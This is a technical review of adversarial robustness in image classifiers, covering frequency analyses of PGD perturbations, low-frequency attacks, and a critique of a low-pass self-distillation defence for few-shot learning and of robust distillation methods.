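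Running PGD on the whole defended model, including the filter, automatically directs the search to low frequencies. If *P* is the low-pass filter and *f* the classifier's score, the gradient of the filtered classifier *f*(*Px*) is *P*∇*f*(*Px*), which contains only frequencies that the filter lets through.

### Where standard attacks put their energy

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 test images and took the Fourier transform of the successful perturbations. The perturbations that fooled an ordinary network had their energy spread about evenly over all frequencies, with a larger share at high frequencies than in photographs. When the network was adversarially trained, the energy was concentrated at low frequencies, much as it is in photographs.

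Whether attacks on ordinary networks rely mainly on high frequencies depends on the dataset. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) measured which frequencies of a PGD perturbation most affected the network's top logit. These were high for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, but low to middle for ordinary networks on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of it. Adversarial training moved them lower on CIFAR-10 and only concentrated them further on the other two datasets. Shrinking the ImageNet images did not remove the difference. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also found that attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network relied less on high frequencies than attacks on its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

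The frequencies also depend on the model's architecture. In *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) found mainly high-frequency distortion when they attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and middle to low frequencies for two transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The ResNet result seems to contradict the low-to-middle frequencies that Maiya and colleagues found on the same dataset, but the two groups used different attacks and measures. As Yin and colleagues point out, the statistics "ultimately depend on how the adversary constructs the perturbation".

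Filtering adversarial samples after they are made is therefore a poor test of a defence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and then passed the adversarial samples through low-pass filters of increasing width. The accuracy of convolutional networks rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the filter let through more high frequencies. Chen and colleagues conclude that filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce a convolutional network's vulnerability. However, they computed the attacks without the filter, so the experiment shows only where in the spectrum the energy of a default attack lies. Even though the attacks did not account for the filter, the best filter left most images misclassified.

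### What networks can read from high frequencies

The best evidence for the assumption is that networks use detail people cannot see. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into low- and high-frequency parts at radius 12 and tested a ResNet-18 on both. In the eight examples they present, the network correctly classified the original and the nearly invisible high-frequency part but misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original. They chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so they do not show how common it is.

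Yin and colleagues obtained a stronger result by training and testing ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Networks given only high frequencies reached more than 50% accuracy from detail that people could hardly see. Accuracy was still above 30% when aggressive low-pass filtering reduced the pictures to blobs of colour.

High-frequency patterns are much less useful for classifying ordinary images. Wang and colleagues trained networks on one part of the spectrum and tested them on unfiltered CIFAR-10 images. Training on frequencies within radius 4 gave 61.7% accuracy, and training on the frequencies outside it gave 20.0%. Training only on frequencies beyond radius 8 or 12 reduced accuracy to the 10% expected from guessing. These results may understate how informative the high frequencies are, because those networks had never seen the low frequencies that dominate the test images.

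Wang and colleagues, who had noticed that robust networks tend to have smooth filters, also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to fine detail by smoothing the filters in its first layer. Under PGD with a budget of 0.03, accuracy rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Applying the same smoothing to an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy under attack from 40.3% to 33.7%.

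### Robust networks and low frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) found further evidence linking robustness to low frequencies in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They trained a ResNet-18 on greyscale CIFAR-10 with an extra loss that made the similarities between its features for different images match those in recordings from a mouse's visual cortex. The average perturbation needed to fool the network rose from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. Half the perturbation's energy lay below 0.316 cycles per pixel, down from 0.442.

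They also built hybrid images from the low frequencies of one picture and the high frequencies of another, and moved the cutoff between them until the network was equally likely to assign either picture's class. That cutoff was 0.528 of the highest frequency along one axis for the ordinary network and 0.371 for the mouse-trained one, so the mouse-trained network needed fewer low frequencies to recognise a picture. The 2022 study *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* similarly reports that the preferred spatial frequencies of robust networks are closer to those of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex.

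Li and colleagues then compared published CIFAR-10 networks, including seven built to resist attacks and two built to resist ordinary corruptions. The smallest successful perturbations had lower frequencies for all the robust networks than for ordinary ones, and larger perturbations tended to have lower frequencies. This is only a correlation, and it was weak in another of their experiments. A network trained with monkey recordings needed perturbations 37% larger than its baseline did, but their half-energy frequency fell only from 0.316 to 0.306.

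An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 would still fool the mouse-trained network on nearly every image, because that budget is three standard deviations above the average size of the perturbations that fooled it.

### Trade-offs between frequency bands

Making a network less sensitive to high frequencies can make it more sensitive to low ones. Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to images, one at a time and at the same strength, and measured the errors each caused. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy images greatly reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the very lowest.

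The same trade-off appeared with ordinary image corruptions. Noise has a relatively large high-frequency component, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Trained on Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
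| Adversarially trained | 87.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| Low-pass filter at the input | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% |

Yin and colleagues added low-frequency noise with the same average spectrum as fog to the training images. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that low frequencies are harder to ignore because they carry so much of the information in photographs.

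Measured sensitivity also depends on the method. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) added noise through a block-by-block DCT and found that sensitivity generally fell from low to high frequencies, for both ordinary networks and an adversarially trained one. This is nearly the opposite of what Yin and colleagues found for their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measured sensitivity from gradients and concluded that it depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

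Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, treat reliance on low frequencies as a weakness of adversarial training. Their module separates the features after the first layer into low- and high-frequency parts, processes the high-frequency part further and recombines the two. A loss term keeps the network from neglecting the high frequencies. Adding the module to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.69% to 53.76% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.86% to 30.27% on CIFAR-100. If low-frequency reliance were the source of robustness, restoring high frequencies should have lowered accuracy under attack. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.46 points when they added the module to TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training.

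Zhang and colleagues also adversarially trained smaller networks using either the high-frequency or the low-frequency features alone. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.27% with the high-frequency features and 46.13% with the low-frequency ones. These are frequencies in feature maps, not in the image, but the result suggests that high-frequency information need not be fragile if training includes attacks.

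### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, directly tested whether an attacker needs high frequencies. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet images, restricted to the lowest-frequency DCT coefficients. The table converts their mean squared errors into a typical change per colour value. The attack did not cap the largest change, so these figures are not directly comparable with a budget of 8/255.

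| Frequencies allowed, in each direction | Coefficients the attacker controls | Success | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 1.3/255 |
| Lowest eighth | 2,352 | 100% | 2.1/255 |
| Lowest sixteenth | 588 | 95.5% | 3.2/255 |
| Lowest thirty-second | 147 | 56.0% | 3.2/255 |

Taking away 98% of the coefficients did not prevent a single success, although the perturbations had to be somewhat larger.

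Guo and colleagues also attacked defences that discard fine detail, using an attack that relies only on the predicted label. Against JPEG compression and a reduction to three bits per colour value, the ordinary version made no progress in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced the typical change to about 8/255 without any information about which defence was in place. On an undefended network, restricting the search to low frequencies cut the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128.

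Adversarially trained ImageNet networks were also vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested one such network alone and behind the image-processing steps of the four best defences from a 2017 competition. Each attack could perturb only about 18% of the DCT coefficients, chosen from the low, middle or high frequencies or at random. The low-frequency attack always worked best. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, it made the defended networks roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one. The winning defence put a trained denoiser in front of the network, but low-frequency perturbations computed without the denoiser succeeded just as often when it was present.

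In several of these tests, the restricted attack beat the standard, unrestricted one, although the unrestricted attack could have chosen the same perturbations. Tests using the standard attack had therefore overstated the networks' robustness.

Low-frequency perturbations can still be a threat even though they are easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that these perturbations were visible at 16/255 but did not change what the pictures appeared to show. They suggested that relying on low frequencies might therefore protect models against imperceptible attacks without adversarial training. But Maiya and colleagues report that such perturbations are imperceptible on the larger datasets, where they used a budget of 4/255. The usual threat model also allows any perturbation within the budget, visible or not.

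The CIFAR-10 results fit the assumption better. Sharma and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, and restricting the attack to low frequencies weakened it. Their success rates seem to include images that the network already misclassified without an attack. If so, the full attack reduced accuracy from 87.1% to 45.4%, while an attack limited to the 16 lowest-frequency coefficients per channel reduced it to 73.5%. An attack using a quarter of the coefficients still reduced accuracy to 53.6%.

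Maiya and colleagues attacked one frequency at a time and found ordinary CIFAR-10 networks more vulnerable at high frequencies and adversarially trained ones at low frequencies. Each attack also included some higher frequencies, because taking the sign of a smooth wave turns it into a square wave, which contains them. They also found that putting more emphasis on low-frequency attacks during adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased robustness up to a point, then reduced it sharply, so a CIFAR-10 defence has to cover both ends of the spectrum.

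Recent attacks also succeed at low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) ran PGD at 8/255 on models that process both images and text, and found low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted versions all highly effective. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that transfers well between architectures and whose perturbations are concentrated at low frequencies.

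Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation, without relying on a fixed frequency cut-off. Amerehi and Healy tested it against attacks that changed the image's pixels or the strength or phase of its frequency components. The attacks reduced an ImageNet ResNet-50's accuracy to 1–13%, and purification raised it to 64–67%. But the attacks' loss included only the classifier, so they weren't optimized to survive purification. The test therefore covers perturbations with many different spectra, but doesn't show how well purification would resist an attack designed for it.

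## Self-distillation from low-frequency images

A low-pass filter in front of an ordinary classifier removes detail that the classifier relies on, so clean accuracy falls. Distillation may recover some of it by training a student to respond to a filtered image as its teacher responds to the original. Nayak and colleagues built a defence on this idea for few-shot learning, in which a classifier must learn each new class from one or five labelled examples. They reported 60.55% accuracy under PGD on a task where the best competing method, which trains on adversarial samples, reached 32.33%. The defence trains quickly and without attacks, but its robust accuracy was probably measured with an attack that ignored the filter. The defence also depends on fine-tuning with clean copies of the test images.

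### The few-shot task

Few-shot learning is a hard case for adversarial training, which needs more data than ordinary training. The network first trains on many images from a set of base classes. It then gets a new task with five classes that were not among the base classes, with one or five labelled images of each (the support set) and 15 unlabelled images of each to classify (the query set). Random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Nayak and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 such tasks, taken from CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, or from Mini-ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Their main network was a 12-layer ResNet.

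Earlier robust methods used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small practice tasks, and generated adversarial samples for every task. Nayak and colleagues trained without either. They report a total time, including training and inference, of 5,400 seconds, compared with 27,582 for the strongest competitor.

### Pretraining with a shrinking filter

Pretraining has two steps. A teacher *T* learns the base classes from clean images with cross-entropy. A student *S* with the same architecture then starts from the teacher's weights and minimises

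$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\Big[-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)-\cos\big(S(P_r x_i),\,T(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *b* is the number of images, *P_r* is a low-pass filter of radius *r*, and *S* and *T* are the student's and teacher's logits. The cross-entropy term uses the student's probabilities on the unfiltered image. The cosine term encourages the student's logits on the filtered image to point in the same direction as the teacher's logits on the unfiltered image.

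A filter with a large radius lets most perturbations through, and one with a small radius leaves the student little to learn from. Nayak and colleagues therefore draw a radius at random for each training image and gradually favour smaller ones. On CIFAR-FS the radii run from 16 down to 2. At the start, radius 16 has a weight of 1, and each smaller radius has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so the student gets radius 16 about 21% of the time and radius 2 less than 1% of the time. When training accuracy on images filtered at the favoured radius reaches 98%, the favoured radius drops by one. The drops become less frequent as training continues, because the student takes longer to reach 98% on blurrier images.

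Suppose there are three base classes, the image belongs to the first, and the teacher's logits on it are (4, 1, 0). The radius drawn is 10, which keeps 305 of the 1,024 frequency components in each colour channel. The student's logits are (3, 1, 0) on the original and (1, 2, 0) on the filtered copy. The cross-entropy on the original is 0.17, and the cosine similarity between the teacher's logits and the student's logits on the filtered copy is 0.65, so the loss is −0.48. If training changes the student's logits on the filtered copy to (2, 1, 0), the cosine similarity rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to −0.81. The student then classifies the filtered copy correctly, even though the cross-entropy term uses only the original.

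### Fine-tuning and prediction

For a new task, Nayak and colleagues put a fresh classification layer on top of the student's logits, which now serve as features. The layer compares the direction of an image's features with one direction per class, and each class direction starts as the average of that class's support features. They then fine-tune the whole network for 25 epochs with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}}=\mathrm{CE}(\text{support})+H(\text{query})-\frac{1}{n_q}\sum_{i=1}^{n_q}\cos\big(S(P_r x_i),\,S(x_i)\big)$$

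CE is the cross-entropy on the labelled support images. *H* is the average entropy of the predictions on the *n_q* query images, and lowering it makes those predictions more confident. The cosine term matches each query image with its filtered copy and requires no label. Using the unlabelled test batch in this way is called transductive fine-tuning. The undefended baseline also uses it, but without the cosine term.

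To classify an image, the defence filters it at all 15 radii, runs the network on each copy, and picks the class with the largest weighted sum of logits:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\sum_{r=2}^{16}w_r\,S_c(P_r x)$$

The weights *w_r* are the ones used at the end of pretraining. Suppose only radii 2, 3 and 4 existed, with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64, and that after a perturbation the true class had leads of 0.20, 0.05 and −0.15 at those radii. The weighted lead would be 0.20 + 0.04 − 0.096 = 0.144, so the prediction would be correct even though the least filtered copy, at radius 4, gives the wrong class.

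### The reported accuracies

Nayak and colleagues attacked the query images with 20 steps of PGD at the usual budget of 8/255. The table compares their method with the baseline and with adversarial querying, which attacks the query images of its practice tasks during training. Adversarial querying is the most robust of the nine competing versions they list.

| Data and method | Clean, one example | PGD, one example | Clean, five examples | PGD, five examples |
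|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS, baseline | 68.40% | 0.01% | 81.81% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying | 52.38% | 32.33% | 69.25% | 44.80% |
| CIFAR-FS, low-frequency distillation | 65.03% | 60.55% | 79.79% | 75.93% |
| Mini-ImageNet, baseline | 59.87% | 0.00% | 75.88% | 0.00% |
| Mini-ImageNet, adversarial querying | 37.91% | 20.59% | 57.87% | 31.52% |
| Mini-ImageNet, low-frequency distillation | 54.05% | 53.63% | 66.33% | 65.80% |

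Under AutoAttack, accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 62.05% with one example and 77.08% with five. The abstract of the journal version, which Nayak and colleagues published online in February 2024, repeats the one-example figures for both attacks.

The ablations show how much each part of the method contributes. These are the CIFAR-FS results with one example per class:

| Version | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
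|---|---|---|---|
| Radius 2, no teacher | 22.42% | 22.40% | 22.32% |
| Radius 2, with teacher | 45.01% | 44.16% | 44.28% |
| Radius 2, with teacher and matching in fine-tuning | 61.49% | 60.73% | 60.83% |
| The same at radius 16 | 63.48% | 1.99% | 3.19% |
| The same with all radii equally likely | 63.90% | 52.63% | 55.80% |
| Full method with shrinking radius | 65.03% | 60.55% | 62.05% |

Without a teacher, the student matches its own logits on the filtered and unfiltered images, and accuracy ends up barely above chance. One possible reason is that adding the same number to every logit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but pushes all cosine similarities towards 1. For example, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 4) have a cosine of 0.06. Adding 100 to each entry raises it to 0.9995, although the two predictions still favour different classes. Features that all point in nearly the same direction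 are of little use to a classification layer that compares directions. A fixed teacher prevents this because the student can't change the teacher's logits. Subtracting the mean from each set of logits before computing the cosine might prevent it without a teacher.

The choice of distance made little difference once there was a teacher. With one example per class, accuracy under PGD was 61.09% with KL divergence and 60.10% with MMD. MMD had the best clean accuracy of the three, at 67.94%.

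The result at radius 16 is the most informative because that filter removes only the corners of the frequency grid, and the network has almost no robustness with it. So matching filtered copies does not by itself make a network robust. Robustness appears only when the filter at prediction time is narrow. Either an attacker can do little with the few frequencies that remain, or the attack put its perturbation into frequencies that the filter then removed.

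### Fine-tuning on clean copies of the test images

Nayak and colleagues fine-tune on the clean query images, then attack those same images and measure accuracy. This gives the defender an unperturbed copy of every test image, but in practice an attacker would submit only the perturbed image. A defender who already had the originals could classify those instead.

The matching term uses this advantage by training the network to give the filtered copy of a query image the same features as the full image. A task has only 75 query images, and even heavily blurred copies are easy to tell apart, so the network can learn each copy individually. At radius 2, adding the term raised clean accuracy from 45.01% to 61.49%, a surprisingly large gain for images blurred to patches of colour.

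Nayak and colleagues also tested a version without transductive fine-tuning and varied the number of query images. The gap is clean accuracy minus accuracy under PGD, in percentage points.

| Query images | Clean, transductive | PGD, transductive | Gap | Clean, not transductive | PGD, not transductive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62.95% | 60.47% | 2.5 | 55.22% | 41.64% | 13.6 |
| 50 | 63.24% | 59.30% | 3.9 | 55.10% | 41.77% | 13.3 |
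| 75 | 65.03% | 60.55% | 4.5 | 55.00% | 41.55% | 13.5 |
| 100 | 64.30% | 58.90% | 5.4 | 55.03% | 41.63% | 13.4 |
| 125 | 64.94% | 59.08% | 5.9 | 54.98% | 41.55% | 13.4 |

With transductive fine-tuning, the gap more than doubles as the batch grows from 25 to 125 images, but it stays about the same without fine-tuning. This is consistent with the network partly memorising the batch, since a small batch is easier to memorise, although the differences between neighbouring rows are within the margin of error.

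The relevant figures for a defence that must handle unseen images are 41.55% with one example per class and 61.82% with five. Using these figures also reduces the lead over adversarial querying, which does not fine-tune on the query images, from 28 points to 9 under PGD with one example per class.

Attacked images in the fine-tuning batch could make things even worse. The network's features for the unfiltered image would be the ones the attacker wanted, and the matching term would pull the filtered copy's features towards them. Nayak and colleagues did not test this case.

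### Signs that the attack missed the filter

AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as 20-step PGD, because it starts with a stronger, 100-step version of PGD. But across the main text and the supplement, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack in 27 of the 28 defended CIFAR-FS configurations with results for both attacks. In the other, it is 0.08 points lower.

Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, but on a network with four convolutional layers, accuracy was 34.13% under PGD and 42.75% under AutoAttack. If both attacks ran on the complete defence, plain PGD broke at least 8.6% of the images while all four parts of AutoAttack failed on them, which would be very odd.

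The result is much less odd if both attacks ran on the bare network and the defence then filtered the resulting images. They would then be transfer attacks, and the attack that is stronger against the bare network need not transfer better. AutoAttack runs its later parts only on images that the earlier parts failed to fool. Against an undefended network, such as the baseline (0.00%), it can stop after the first part, and none of its parts searches for the perturbation most likely to survive a filter. Its 100 steps may even overfit the perturbation to the bare network, making it transfer worse than one produced in 20 steps.

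The small gap between clean and robust accuracy also supports this. On Mini-ImageNet with one example, PGD lowered accuracy from 54.05% to 53.63%, a loss of less than 1% of the network's correct answers. Adversarial querying lost almost half of its correct answers on the same data, and even the best network on RobustBench loses about a fifth.

The paper's definitions also fit this reading. Nayak and colleagues define an adversarial query image as one that fools *S*, the network without the filters or the weighted sum. They also plot an ordinary network's features for attacked images. That network misclassifies every attacked image but classifies some of the filtered copies correctly, so the attack did not account for the filter, at least in that demonstration.

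This evidence doesn't prove that the attack was mis-aimed, though the inference is fairly strong. Nayak and colleagues never state whether the gradients passed through the filtering and averaging, and *S* could be loose shorthand for the whole defence. A faulty AutoAttack run could also explain the reversed order while leaving the PGD result intact. For example, standard AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, but a five-class task has only four, and the paper gives no AutoAttack setting except the budget, so readers can't tell whether this was adjusted. Checking the released code to see whether the function that the attack differentiates includes the filters and the weighted sum would settle the matter.

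### What passes the filter

Nayak and colleagues' filter keeps the frequencies whose distance from the centre of the grid is less than *r*. At radius 2, these are the constant component, its four nearest neighbours and the four diagonal ones, or 9 of the 1,024 components in each colour channel. Because the pixels are real numbers, opposite components are complex conjugates, so 9 real numbers are enough to specify all 9 components. A filtered colour image can therefore be described by 27 numbers, compared with 3,072 for the original.

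A uniform shift, which adds 8/255 to every value in a channel, contains only the constant component, so the filter leaves it unchanged. A perturbation that adds or subtracts 8/255 at random in each pixel spreads its energy evenly over all the components, and the filter keeps only 9/1,024 of that energy. The typical change per pixel is proportional to the square root of the energy, so it falls from 8/255 to 0.75/255.

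| Radius | Components kept per channel | Random ±8/255 after filtering | Uniform shift of 8/255 after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.75/255 | 8/255 |
| 4 | 45 | 1.7/255 | 8/255 |
| 8 | 193 | 3.5/255 | 8/255 |
| 16 | 793 | 7.0/255 | 8/255 |

At radius 2, the uniform shift is more than ten times as large as what remains of the random perturbation. The last row also helps explain why accuracy collapsed at radius 16, where nearly all of any perturbation gets through.

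A mis-aimed attack looks even weaker on larger images. Mini-ImageNet images are usually 84 by 84 pixels, so a radius of 2 keeps 9 of 7,056 components, which would reduce the random perturbation to 0.29/255. If pretraining also reached such small radii on Mini-ImageNet, this could explain why PGD had almost no effect there.

Averaging over 15 radii gives no extra protection against a uniform shift. All 15 filters keep the 9 central components, so a perturbation made only of these reaches every copy at full strength. For example, an attacker could raise the red channel by 8/255 and lower the blue one by the same amount, which would give every copy the same slightly warmer tint.

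The filter can even amplify a perturbation. Suppose the attacker adds 8/255 to the top half of a channel and subtracts it from the bottom half. This perturbation is a square wave, and the filter keeps only its lowest-frequency sine wave, which peaks at 10.2/255. So the filtered adversarial image can differ from the filtered original by more than the attacker's per-pixel budget.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

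The sign in the PGD update makes it especially bad at hitting a filtered network by accident. Take a row of four pixels (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) and a linear classifier with the score 5*a* − 3*b* + 5*c* − 3*d*, and let the filter replace every pixel with the mean of the four. One PGD step of size 8 then has these effects:

| Where the attacker computes the gradient | Change to the pixels | Fall in score without the filter | Fall in score with the filter |
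|---|---|---|---|
| On the bare classifier | −8, +8, −8, +8 | 128 | 0 |
| Through the filter | −8, −8, −8, −8 | 32 | 32 |

The bare gradient contains a low-frequency part because the weights average 1. Taking the sign removes that part, since the alternating part is larger and determines the sign at every pixel. A defender who ran only the first attack would conclude that the filtered classifier was immune.

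Aiming the attack properly takes no special technique. Filtering is linear, and the weighted sum of logits is smooth, so for the attacker's loss *L* on the summed logits *F*, the chain rule gives the gradient exactly:

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{r=2}^{16}w_r\,P_r\,J_S(P_r x)^{\top}\,\nabla_F L$$

*J_S* is the matrix of derivatives of the student's logits with respect to its input. Each step computes the gradient at each of the 15 filtered copies, filters it again at the same radius and sums the results. Standard software does this automatically if the filters are part of the model it differentiates. Prediction is deterministic, so the attacker doesn't have to average over repeated runs. The only obstacle is compute, since each step needs 15 forward and backward passes. Twenty steps need 300 of each, which is manageable for 75 small images, but the total would be large for 1,000 tasks.

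The student might still have some robustness to such an attack. The low-frequency part varies a great deal between photographs, and overall brightness often differs by much more than 8/255. A classifier that responded smoothly to the 27 numbers could withstand small changes to them. But the matching term doesn't train the student to respond smoothly to them, since the filtered copy and the original share all 27. The low-frequency attack of Guo and colleagues, which had no per-pixel limit, also needed only 147 coefficients to fool an undefended network on more than half of images.

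### Filtering without distillation

The same research group has tested low-pass filtering on networks it did not retrain, which gives some idea of what the filter does alone. In *DAD*, Nayak, Rawal and Chakraborty (2022) proposed a defence for a trained classifier whose training data are unavailable. A small detector uses the classifier's logits to flag images that look adversarial, and a low-pass filter then cleans those images. They reported that this raised the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 0% to 37.37%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.02 points. The extended version, *DAD++* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2023), filters every image and uses the detector's confidence to set the filter's minimum radius.

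Both papers define adversarial samples as images that fool the bare classifier, so the attack ignores the filter that the defence then applies. In *DAD++*, Nayak and colleagues compare three networks on each of two datasets. In five of the six cases, accuracy after filtering is again higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, the reverse of the usual order. On Tiny ImageNet, it is 39.9% under AutoAttack and 34.12% under PGD. Finding the same pattern where the attack is known to ignore the filter makes it more likely that the few-shot attack ignored it too.

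They also put the filter in front of students trained by distillation without the original data. One such CIFAR-10 student had 90.41% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under PGD. With the detector and filter, its clean accuracy was 89.48% and its accuracy under PGD was 33.64%. This student had not trained on low-frequency images, so a filter can produce respectable robust accuracy against a poorly targeted attack even if the network has not learned to work with it.

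Nayak's doctoral thesis, *Data-efficient Deep Learning Algorithms for Computer Vision Applications*, describes a related defence for models whose weights are hidden. The defence removes high-frequency wavelet coefficients, which describe fine detail at particular places in the image, and trains a second network to restore the lost content.

An attacker who knew about the filter in *DAD* could use it to cause misclassifications. For each flagged image, the method looks for the largest radius at which the prediction differs from the original one, because it assumes the original prediction is wrong. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that a clean image flagged by mistake is therefore likely to get a wrong label, and they introduced the confidence-based minimum radius to reduce such errors. But an attacker could cause the same kind of error deliberately, using a perturbation that triggers the detector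 while leaving the classifier's prediction correct. The defence would then replace that prediction with a wrong one.

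## Training a student on clean images to match a robust teacher

A student trained only on clean images can become robust by imitating a robust teacher. The best-tested student, from *MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), has 53.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about the same as a network of that size gets from good adversarial training. But copying only the teacher's output probabilities often fails, and even the better methods fail when the student is much smaller than its teacher.

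### Copying soft labels

The simplest method trains the student on the teacher's softened probabilities. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, used the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S^{\tau}(x),\,p_T^{\tau}(x)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)$$

Here *p_S* and *p_T* are the student's and teacher's probabilities at temperature τ, and the factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. Goldblum and colleagues set τ to 30 and α to 1, so the student trained without the true labels. A teacher without adversarial training produced students with 0.0% robust accuracy. The table shows how much robustness students gained from robust teachers, measured with 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. MobileNetV2 is a small network for mobile devices, and WideResNets are ResNets with extra channels.

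| Teacher | Teacher, clean | Teacher, PGD | Student | Student, clean | Student, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | ResNet-18 | 76.13% | 40.13% |
| ResNet-18 | 76.54% | 44.46% | MobileNetV2 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| WideResNet | 84.41% | 45.75% | MobileNetV2 | 92.49% | 5.46% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | MobileNetV2 | 85.6% | 21.69% |

The weakest teacher had the most robust students. The result for the student with 5.46% suggests a reason, since that student learned only from its teacher's outputs but has clean accuracy eight points higher than the teacher's. This can happen if the teacher is confident and correct on almost every training image, because its soft labels then contain little more than the true classes, and copying them amounts to ordinary training.

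Adding true labels to the loss has a similar effect. With the ResNet-18 teacher, giving cross-entropy 1% of the weight raised the MobileNetV2 student's clean accuracy to 82.93% but cut its accuracy under PGD from 38.21% to 28.36%. At a weight of 5%, accuracy under PGD fell to 9.65%.

Later tests of soft labels were less favourable. In *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) repeated the experiment with other networks and a Euclidean budget. They found similar robustness when they attacked the student at temperature 1, but much less at the training temperature of 30, which suggests the same saturation that had protected defensive distillation. Saturation probably doesn't explain all of the robustness, since a student that Goldblum and colleagues trained at temperature 1 still had 35.44% accuracy under PGD. Awais and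 colleagues measured only 0.21% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack for a student trained with soft labels. Part of this failure would be due to the true labels if they were given the same 5% weight as in Awais and colleagues' own method.

### Copying input gradients

A student can match its teacher's outputs on every training image and still be much easier to attack, because equal outputs at a point don't imply equal slopes there. Suppose an attacker changes one colour value by δ, and the true class's lead is 2 + δ in the teacher and 2 + 100δ in the student. Both leads are 2 on the clean image, but at δ = −8/255 the teacher's lead is 1.97 and the student's is −1.14, so the student's prediction is wrong.

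Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, therefore matched slopes. Let *J_S* and *J_T* be the gradients of the student's and teacher's cross-entropy with respect to the pixels. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(S(x),y)+\lambda_1\big[\log D(J_T)+\log(1-D(J_S))\big]+\lambda_2\lVert J_S-J_T\rVert_2^2$$

*D* is a discriminator, a small network that estimates the probability that a gradient came from the teacher. It trains to increase the term in brackets while the student trains to reduce it. The method computes pixel gradients at every step and differentiates through them, but it never perturbs an image. An epoch took 347 seconds, compared with 815 for seven-step adversarial training.

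The teacher can be trained on a different dataset from the student, because Chan and colleagues first retrained its final layer on clean images from the new task. They resized or cropped the images to fit the teacher's input, or learned a filter to enlarge them. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as the number of PGD steps increases.

| Network | Clean | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
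| Student of a Tiny ImageNet teacher, resized images | 88.7% | 52.5% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
| Student of a Tiny ImageNet teacher, learned enlargement | 93.2% | 58.8% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Student of an MNIST teacher | 93.6% | 63.6% | 43.5% | – |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.25% | 55.5% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The student trained on resized images was almost as robust as the adversarially trained network. The student trained with learned enlargement looked better than both after five attack steps, but its accuracy had fallen 40 points by the hundredth. The MNIST teacher's student also lost accuracy quickly, from 56.9% at 10 steps to 43.5% at 20, so its real robustness is probably much lower.

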